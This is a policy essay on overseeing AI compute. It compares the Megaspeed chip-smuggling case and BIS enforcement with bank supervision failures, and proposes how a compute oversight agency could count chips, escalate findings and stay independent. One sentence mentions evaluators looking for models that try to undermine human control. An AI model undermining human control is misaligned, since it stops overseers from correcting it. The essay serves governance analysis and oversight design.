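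The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on developers. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate such models itself and fine their developers. A company that only rents out the chips has no duty under the Act to identify its customer or report the training run.

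BIS's threshold catches smaller operations than the EU's. At typical efficiency, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

EU data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s, must also report their energy use. Officials can use those reports to locate large sites, but not to find out who is renting them.

### What BIS could see at Megaspeed

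BIS is a small agency for this work. In recent years it has had fewer than 600 employees, about a fifth of the OCC's planned 2026 staff, to handle every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Congress raised the agency's budget from $191 million to about $235 million for fiscal 2026.

BIS carries out end-use checks, usually by visiting the buyer, to find out whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. It did a little over 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, for goods of all kinds. It has only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. In 2023 one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, as Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald pointed out in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. BIS also needs the host government's cooperation to visit.

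The investigation of Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, shows what these powers can achieve. US authorities suspect the company of helping to move Nvidia's best chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead.

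BIS found Megaspeed, got the seller's records and entered the company's premises within about 18 months. That compares well with the OCC's record at TD Bank. What the agents saw there is not public, and neither department has announced charges against Megaspeed.

Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after the inspection. Bloomberg found that it imported $787 million of them after Nvidia said it had cut the company off, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. A no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it, and many buyers get Nvidia's chips in servers that other firms build and sell.

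BIS could have made those sales illegal without a license by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. It did so on November 23, 2026, 17 months after the inspection and about two weeks after the case became a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's reported relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies because of a "significant risk" of diversion, without asserting that any had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It therefore didn't need to wait for proof. The listing had quick effects. By December 3, the data-center company DayOne had cut ties with one of the listed Malaysian firms, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

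Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, saying that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had supported listing Megaspeed for months, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). A criminal case may explain the delay better. Unnamed sources told the New York Times that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request, and a public listing can warn suspects. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) has announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to answer senators' questions on December 17.

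The same reporting, compiled in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), includes an allegation that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators about the case in August 2025 and that they declined to meet. If that is right, BIS staff were more careful than the senior OCC officials who met Wells Fargo's chief executive in 2005. The Commerce Department said it had acted "strictly by the book".

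In its press release on the November rule, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Agencies do not usually announce that someone else wrote their rules, so the description suggests how far the dispute had gone.

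BIS has the least visibility into chips after they reach their first foreign buyer. A server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, and its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips in 2025, and in October 2026 it announced that its customs officers had seized $12.2 million of servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

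Nobody has a good estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, a wide range that mostly reflects how little anyone can observe.

### Proposals to make providers know their customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks for cloud companies, modeled directly on those in banking. Cloud companies would verify any customer who buys computing power above a high threshold, keep records, and report concerning customers or projects to the government. The threshold would change with the technology so that the scheme covered only the largest AI projects.

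Their main argument for monitoring cloud rentals is that a government cannot easily recall an exported chip, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes. Officials could then block particular users instead of banning sales to a whole country. This makes KYC partly an alternative to stricter export controls, not only an extra burden.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan et al., 2024) describes four jobs cloud providers could do: protect models and data from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them. Verifying what customers are doing is the most ambitious. Providers already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. From this data they could often recognize a large training run without reading the customer's code, but they could not tell whether the resulting model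 would be dangerous.

Newer work focuses on checking operators' claims without having to trust them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Combining several methods would make a false report harder to maintain. But many of the technologies either do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

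In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang described Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for helping detect smuggling. The software's value against a determined smuggler depends on whether the smuggler can avoid running it.

### Where the comparison with banks holds

In both banking and cloud computing, private firms hold the records. A cloud provider knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, as a bank knows its depositors, but the government learns this only if it asks or the law requires firms to report it. The firms also run and pay for the controls, and they earn money from customers the controls might turn away. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That can be true even if many chips reach China, just as a bank can truthfully report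 that it reviews all its alerts and still miss money laundering.

Intermediaries cause trouble in both banking and compute. Wachovia served exchange houses whose own customers it had never vetted. A chipmaker sells to a server maker, which may sell to a distributor, which sells to a data center, which rents to a reseller, which has customers of its own. The person the rules are meant to stop may be five contracts away from the company with the compliance department. Huang told the senators that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), and wrote in his testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

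If the largest cloud companies check their customers carefully and small ones do not, the worst customers will move to the small ones for the weaker checks, as the exchange houses moved to Wachovia.

### Where it breaks down

AI chips are easier to count than payments because they are physical objects. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, comes from one of a few designers and sits in a building that uses a lot of electricity. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can visit and check that the chips are there. The payments that TD Bank failed to monitor existed only as computer records, and no equivalent test can identify criminal money, because drug proceeds look the same as any other dollars.

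The advantage is real but limited. Chips can be moved the day after an inspection, so someone has to count them repeatedly. After the scandal broke, Megaspeed announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A company's audit of itself is the kind of evidence that misled bank examiners. Public information is also incomplete. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and estimated that it covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

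A handful of cloud companies own much of the world's AI computing power, so an agency could get to know each of them well, whereas the OCC alone supervises about a thousand institutions. But the known smuggling cases mostly involve obscure firms like Megaspeed, and a new firm of that kind can open within months.

The biggest difference is in what firms are supposed to look for. Banks and investigators have spent decades learning the signs of laundering, such as consecutively numbered checks, but there is no agreed list of signs of a dangerous AI workload. Training a model that helps design drugs may take the same number of chips and weeks as training one that helps design pathogens. A provider told to report "suspicious" training would probably report every large training run, much as cautious banks file SARs on anything doubtful.

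This objection applies mainly to AI safety rules. Export controls depend largely on who the customer is and who owns it, which a provider can investigate without understanding the customer's work. The bank comparison therefore fits export enforcement fairly well but AI safety rather poorly, and it seems a mistake to argue for or against both at once.

Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle in cloud computing than in banking. A bank has to see the amount of a payment and the parties to it to make the payment, but a cloud provider can rent out chips without seeing the customer's code or data. Customers often choose a provider because it promises not to look. They may be training on medical records, or competing with the provider's own AI models. An inspector who demanded to see the code or data would be asking for more than bank examiners get, and the provider may not have it to give.

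### The view that oversight costs too much

Some opponents think the whole approach would damage what it is meant to protect. Huang's first principle in his Senate testimony is that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. On this view, every license and customer check gives foreign buyers a reason to try a Chinese supplier, and Washington has no influence over those who switch. Nvidia has also opposed building remote "kill switches" into chips, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would find and use them. That argument is strong against a switch that disables chips but weaker against a location check, which doesn't need to be able to turn anything off.

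The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Developers keep finding ways to get more from smaller models, so a rule that covers only the largest training runs will miss capable models trained with less compute. Supporters usually answer that a threshold only selects which projects deserve a closer look. This works if the dangerous models are also the ones that use the most compute, which is likely at the frontier but becomes less likely as each capability takes less compute to achieve.

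In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the goal of keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. They think governments cannot do this for long, and that trying would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure. They would rather spend the effort on defenses, such as better cybersecurity, that work no matter who has the technology.

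Teoh (2026) reported on November 13, in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that bankers said lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia. BIS had not yet issued the new rule, so lenders were reacting to the smuggling investigations and to controls they could only guess at. Most of those projects presumably had nothing to do with smuggling. Earlier action against Megaspeed alone might have spared them, though that could also have scared lenders off.

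## What would a compute oversight agency need to avoid the same failures?

Suppose Congress created an agency to supervise the companies that run large clusters of AI chips in the United States. It would check how many chips each operator has, whether the operator knows who rents them, and whether its controls keep out prohibited customers. Others would judge which AI models are dangerous, because examiners have no agreed list of warning signs to look for. Even with this narrow job, the agency could repeat most of the OCC's mistakes.

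### Counting the chips twice

The OCC criticized TD Bank's monitoring for 11 years, apparently without knowing what share of transactions the bank monitored. A compute agency would need to know what share of an operator's chips appear in its declaration. The agency can't work that out from the declaration alone, so it would also need a count of the operator's chips from someone other than the operator.

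| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own report | The sites and customers the operator lists | Anything the operator leaves out |
| Records on request | A particular contract, audit or customer file | Documents nobody thinks to ask for |
| Continuous data feed | Changes in chip use as they happen | Machines the operator has not connected |
| Chip sales records | How many chips each first buyer received | Resold, second-hand and smuggled chips |
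| Power use | Roughly how large a site is, declared or not | Small clusters, and whether the equipment is AI chips |
| On-chip signals | Roughly where a chip is | Older chips, and chips whose owner has disabled the signal |

The continuous feed has the same weakness as TD Bank's software, which received only the payments the bank sent it. Agency staff could watch a perfect feed from three data centers and never learn about a fourth. Sales and power records are a better check because other companies keep them.

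Take an invented operator that declares 40,000 H100 chips at three sites. The agency asks chipmakers and server makers what they delivered to it:

| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered to the operator and its affiliates | 52,000 |
| Resold or scrapped, with matching records from the buyer or recycler | −2,000 |
| In storage, where an inspector has counted them | −1,500 |
| Should be running | 48,500 |
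| Declared | 40,000 |
| Missing | 8,500 |

Power records can help find the missing chips. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the declared chips should use 56 megawatts. The meters at the three sites show 57, so the missing chips, which would need about 12 megawatts, are probably somewhere else. The agency asks utilities for records of large connections in the names of the operator, its affiliates and its landlords, and finds a leased warehouse that draws 12 megawatts. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can then check whether the missing chips are there. The hidden cluster is about 11 times the size that BIS now treats as "significant", and the agency found it without seeing any customer's code or data.

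This method would not find the 8,500 chips if the operator had secretly shipped them abroad, though the agency would still know that they were missing. If the operator had bought smuggled chips, the sales records would show no gap and power use would be the only clue. Even that could miss a small cluster, since 500 chips use 0.7 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary server room.

The counting would be fairly cheap, but it would give the agency a list of where the country's most valuable computers are and who uses them. Foreign spies and competitors would want that list. The agency could reduce the risk by collecting totals each quarter and reading sensitive files only on the operator's premises. For the rest, it could follow the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six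 levels of confidentiality and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename.

If the agency compartmentalizes information so that each examiner sees only one site, no examiner can notice a fault that runs through the whole company. At least a few people would need to see everything about each operator. The agency should also publish how many findings are open and overdue, which would show how well it is performing without revealing operators' secrets.

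### Access without the power to order repairs

AI companies began testing part of this idea in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervision as a precedent, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Anthropic has since brought six METR staff into its offices, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

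OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to undermine human control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, the nonprofit lab Transluce, published the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

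| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | OCC examiners at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of their access | Agreement with Anthropic | Agreement with OpenAI, within a set scope | Agreement with OpenAI, which decides on further requests | Law |
| What the company can keep out of their public reports | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Examiners publish no reports |
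| Can they force a repair? | No | No | No | Their agency can |

Deep access did produce a finding that Anthropic might not have published about itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Unlike the examiners who wanted orders against HSBC, METR could tell the public what it had found, but it had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

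Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, but only METR and Anthropic can judge whether the redactions went further than that aim required.

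OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The insider who tipped off the OCC about Rabobank would have had little reason to trust such an arrangement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's redaction terms for Apollo do not let the company remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

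Gyges rejects the comparison with bank examiners altogether. He objects that METR has only about 35 employees, that some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, and that Anthropic can end METR's access. The last objection is the most important. METR published an unwelcome finding despite any social ties, but an evaluator that can lose access has a reason to be cautious about publishing another.

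The government has so far left oversight to the companies. In September, six of them signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the terms as "police yourselves". On December 6, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the labs had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The Rabobank case shows the risk that a company will hide an outside review it dislikes.

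### An order unless somebody signs

At HSBC, examiners with full legal access twice wanted an order and did not get one. A compute agency could make delay harder with a rule like this:

1. Examiners enter every weakness that the operator must correct in one register, with a deadline of no more than 180 days and a test that will show whether the repair works.
2. A finding becomes overdue if the repair has not passed the test by the deadline. It counts as a repeat if it has the same cause as another finding at any of the operator's sites in the past five years.
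3. Within 30 days of either event, the agency must order the operator to make the repair by a fixed date. An operator that misses this date can't add chips until the repair passes.
4. The head of supervision can delay the order by 90 days by signing written reasons. The agency's head can sign for one more delay of 90 days. Auditors outside the agency get the reasons the same day, and the public gets them a year later.

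An overdue repair can therefore wait at most 390 days. Under this rule, a named official would have had to explain by 2016 why TD Bank had not acted on the OCC's 2015 criticism about high-risk customers.

Officials could still avoid the rule through how they classify and close weaknesses. Suppose examiners find 12 weaknesses at one operator over two years, all because it never asks resellers who their customers are. The agency calls five "observations", which have no deadline. It closes four because the operator has promised new software. It describes the last three as separate problems at separate sites, and the operator fixes each one locally before the deadline. The register then shows no overdue or repeat findings, although the operator still doesn't know who uses its chips.

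The wording of the rule can prevent some of this, because it counts a fault as a repeat if it has the same cause as an earlier one, and it requires examiners to test a repair before they close a finding. But someone still has to decide what caused a fault and whether it is serious enough to be a finding. Outside auditors should therefore reread a random sample of observations and closed findings every year, and examiners should be able to attach a written dissent that their managers can't delete.

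The rule might also lead examiners to record fewer findings, as when OCC officials avoided a mandatory order at Wells Fargo by finding no violation. To limit this risk, the first order only sets a repair deadline. Operators that report their own faults could get longer deadlines, which would give them a reason to look for faults.

The extra work seems manageable. If 20 operators each received six findings a year and a quarter became overdue, senior officials would have 30 decisions to make, or two or three a month.

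### Looking at the whole operator

The OCC examined HSBC one business at a time and missed problems they all shared. A compute agency would make the same mistake if it inspected each data center separately when one head office approves every customer. A team should review the whole operator once a year, starting with the chip count and the register of findings.

METR has shown that outsiders can review AI companies in this way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four companies, rather than particular models, and METR intends to repeat the exercise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) likewise argues that many risks depend on a company's controls and procedures as much as on its models. But a broad review can be shallow, and the full review that exposed HSBC's worst gaps took the OCC about a year, so the team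 should use the count to pick a few areas to examine in depth.

The agency should also interview people who know what the records leave out. At TD Bank, employees knew for years that the bank's monitoring software did not receive most domestic ACH payments. The best sources at a compute operator would probably be the people who run its billing, its equipment inventory and the software that assigns jobs to chips. Examiners should choose whom to interview and not have to name them to managers. The law should protect employees who warn only their managers, and whistleblower awards should not depend on a large penalty.

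US aviation's confidential system for reporting safety problems is worth copying. Pilots and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, and NASA removes names before sharing them. NASA has received more than two million reports. That number doesn't prove that the system prevents accidents, but it suggests that people will report more freely to an office that can't punish them. Operators may fear that a tip line would leak trade secrets, which is a reason to staff it with people who have security clearances.

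One agency should be in charge of the register and have the power to act on what it finds, which the IRS lacks when it examines money-services businesses. The agency should tell BIS and other agencies about cases it has left open as well as those it plans to act on. They should have to pass on what they know about an operator within 30 days.

Prosecutors will sometimes need secrecy, as they may have in the Megaspeed case. They could submit a written request for a delay, with an expiry date. A single lead agency can make the same mistake everywhere, so it needs an outside auditor even more than the bank regulators do.

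### How many people would it take?

The following estimate shows how an agency could avoid the OCC's shortage of examiners at HSBC, but all its inputs are invented:

- There are 20 operators, and a yearly review of each takes 40 examiner-weeks.
- The operators have 100 sites. Two examiners spend a week at each site twice a year.
- Each operator gets six findings a year, and each finding takes three examiner-weeks to follow up.
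- An examiner has 40 working weeks a year after holidays, training and sick leave.

Reviews take 800 weeks of examiners' time, site visits 400 and follow-ups 360. That is 1,560 weeks, or 39 examiners working 40 weeks each. The agency would also need 26 specialists, such as data engineers, chip experts, lawyers and investigators, and one manager or support worker for every five examiners and specialists, bringing the total staff to 78.

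| Change to the inputs | Examiners | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 78 |
| No follow-ups | 30 | 67 |
| AI tools cut review and follow-up time by a quarter | 32 | 70 |
| 200 sites | 49 | 90 |
| 40 operators | 68 | 113 |
| Each review takes 110 weeks | 74 | 120 |
| 40 operators, 200 sites and 110-week reviews | 148 | 209 |

An estimate of 40 person-weeks per review may be too optimistic. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That study covered one question at one company, so a review of four questions that size would take about 110 person-weeks. Counting chips and checking customer files is simpler work, so the right figure may lie between 40 and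 110.

The basic estimate also comes to about two examiners per operator, the same number the OCC had at HSBC. That might be enough for a company with five sites and one customer database, but not for a very large cloud provider. Follow-ups are the easiest thing to cut when budgets are tight, because nobody outside would notice at first. Cutting them would save only 11 posts and leave nobody to check whether repairs worked.

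Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. At an assumed $300,000 per post, including overhead, the agency would cost about $20 million to $63 million a year. Even the higher figure is little more than a quarter of BIS's budget. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluations like METR's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

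Hiring could be harder, because an AI company can pay a good engineer several times a government salary. Congress lets the OCC set its own pay outside the normal civil service scale, and it could do the same for a compute agency. The agency also wouldn't need many people who could build an advanced AI model. Most of its work would be reconciling inventories, tracing ownership and reading contracts, which auditors and customs investigators already know how to do.

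AI tools could match invoices to serial numbers and search thousands of contracts for the same hidden owner. But the best tools come from companies the agency might be examining. METR, for example, took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models, mostly for data analysis. A government agency should pay for its tools, run them on its own machines where it can, and check important results with a model from another developer. An examiner should still have to confirm and sign each finding.

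Hiring alone would probably not have produced an earlier order against HSBC, and extra examiners without an escalation rule might simply write more warnings.

### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Making an agency independent of the president is a separate problem from making it independent of industry, and it has recently become harder to do by law. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress could not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, and that people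 who exercise the president's power must answer to him.

The same reasoning would almost certainly apply to a compute agency that could order repairs. Congress could give its head a five-year term, but the president could fire that person at any time. The court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day as that ruling, but it did so because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would not have. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire ftc member but not Fed director* describes the Federal Reserve ruling as narrow. The justices did not settle how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials.

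Congress still has other tools, including Senate confirmation, quorums, supermajority votes and rules of procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Quorums and supermajorities would usually make it harder for an agency to act, and regulators did too little about the four banks. Congress could instead make a repair order the default and require four of five commissioners to agree before the agency delays one. Vacant seats would then make delay harder. A president determined to protect an operator could still fire commissioners until the rest agreed, but the firings would be public.

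The court's ruling also allows for an outside auditor. The majority accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. GAO, which already works for Congress, could receive the signed reasons for delay, reread the sample of closed findings, and automatically review the agency after any large criminal case against an operator. Banking law already requires an inspector general's review when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. Money-laundering failures usually cost the fund nothing, which helps explain why nobody has published a review of the OCC's work at TD Bank.

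Funding is the other common concern:

| Source of money | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | No operator can threaten to take its fees elsewhere | Congress can cut the budget, perhaps after lobbying by operators |
| Fees that the agency keeps | The budget can grow with the industry | The agency depends on its largest payers |
| Levy paid to the Treasury, with a minimum budget set by law | Operators pay, but the agency doesn't depend on any one of them | Congress can still change the minimum |

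The levy looks best. If the operators had 5 million chips in total, the basic agency would cost less than $5 a chip each year. A levy per chip gives operators another reason to hide some, but the count from sales records would help the agency catch that. Still, the bank cases suggest that funding may matter less than people often assume. FinCEN's staff shrank after its budget grew, and the OCC planned to cut supervisors it could afford to keep.

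Riggs hired the examiner who had led its OCC examinations, so the agency should make its lead examiners wait at least a year before working for a firm they examined, as Congress later required for banks. The same rule should cover the officials who decide on orders. A much longer wait would shrink an already small pool of recruits, and it might have kept out people like the former U.S. Bank employee who, as an OCC examiner, found evidence that the bank was capping its alerts. Rotating lead examiners every few years would limit personal loyalty, but some knowledge would be lost with each change. At Riggs, though, the OCC remained lenient for months after the lead examiner changed.

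Employment bars don't stop a company from buying a private assessor outright, a risk that doesn't arise with a government agency. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to Mowshowitz. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

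### Which requirements have the best evidence?

A well-documented failure doesn't prove that the proposed remedy would work, so the ranking considers both:

| Rank | Requirement | Evidence of the problem | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A count from an independent source | Strong: HSBC, Wachovia, TD Bank and U.S. Bank | Fairly strong, because a comparison of totals would have exposed TD Bank's gap |
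| 2 | Orders by default, with signed reasons for delay | Strong: HSBC, Riggs, TD Bank and Wells Fargo | Mixed, because officials got around earlier rules |
| 3 | A yearly review of the whole operator | Strong, but mainly from HSBC | Good, because a full review there found what 43 narrower examinations had missed |
| 4 | A protected channel for insiders | Moderate: TD Bank and Wachovia | Moderate: the Rabobank tip worked, but an HSBC tip led nowhere |
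| 5 | Enough skilled staff | Moderate: HSBC | Limited, because more findings don't ensure action |
| 6 | One lead agency with a duty to share | Moderate for non-banks, weak for the four banks | Limited |
| 7 | Special funding, rotation and employment bars | Weak outside Riggs | Mixed |

Outside audit has no separate row because its main use is to enforce the second requirement. It may be the most important part of that requirement, since the OCC already had strict escalation policies on paper.

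Work on the first item could start before Congress creates the agency. BIS can already ask chipmakers for their sales records, as it did in the Megaspeed case. It could compare those records with the number of chips the largest data-center operators say they have, starting with the operators willing to answer.
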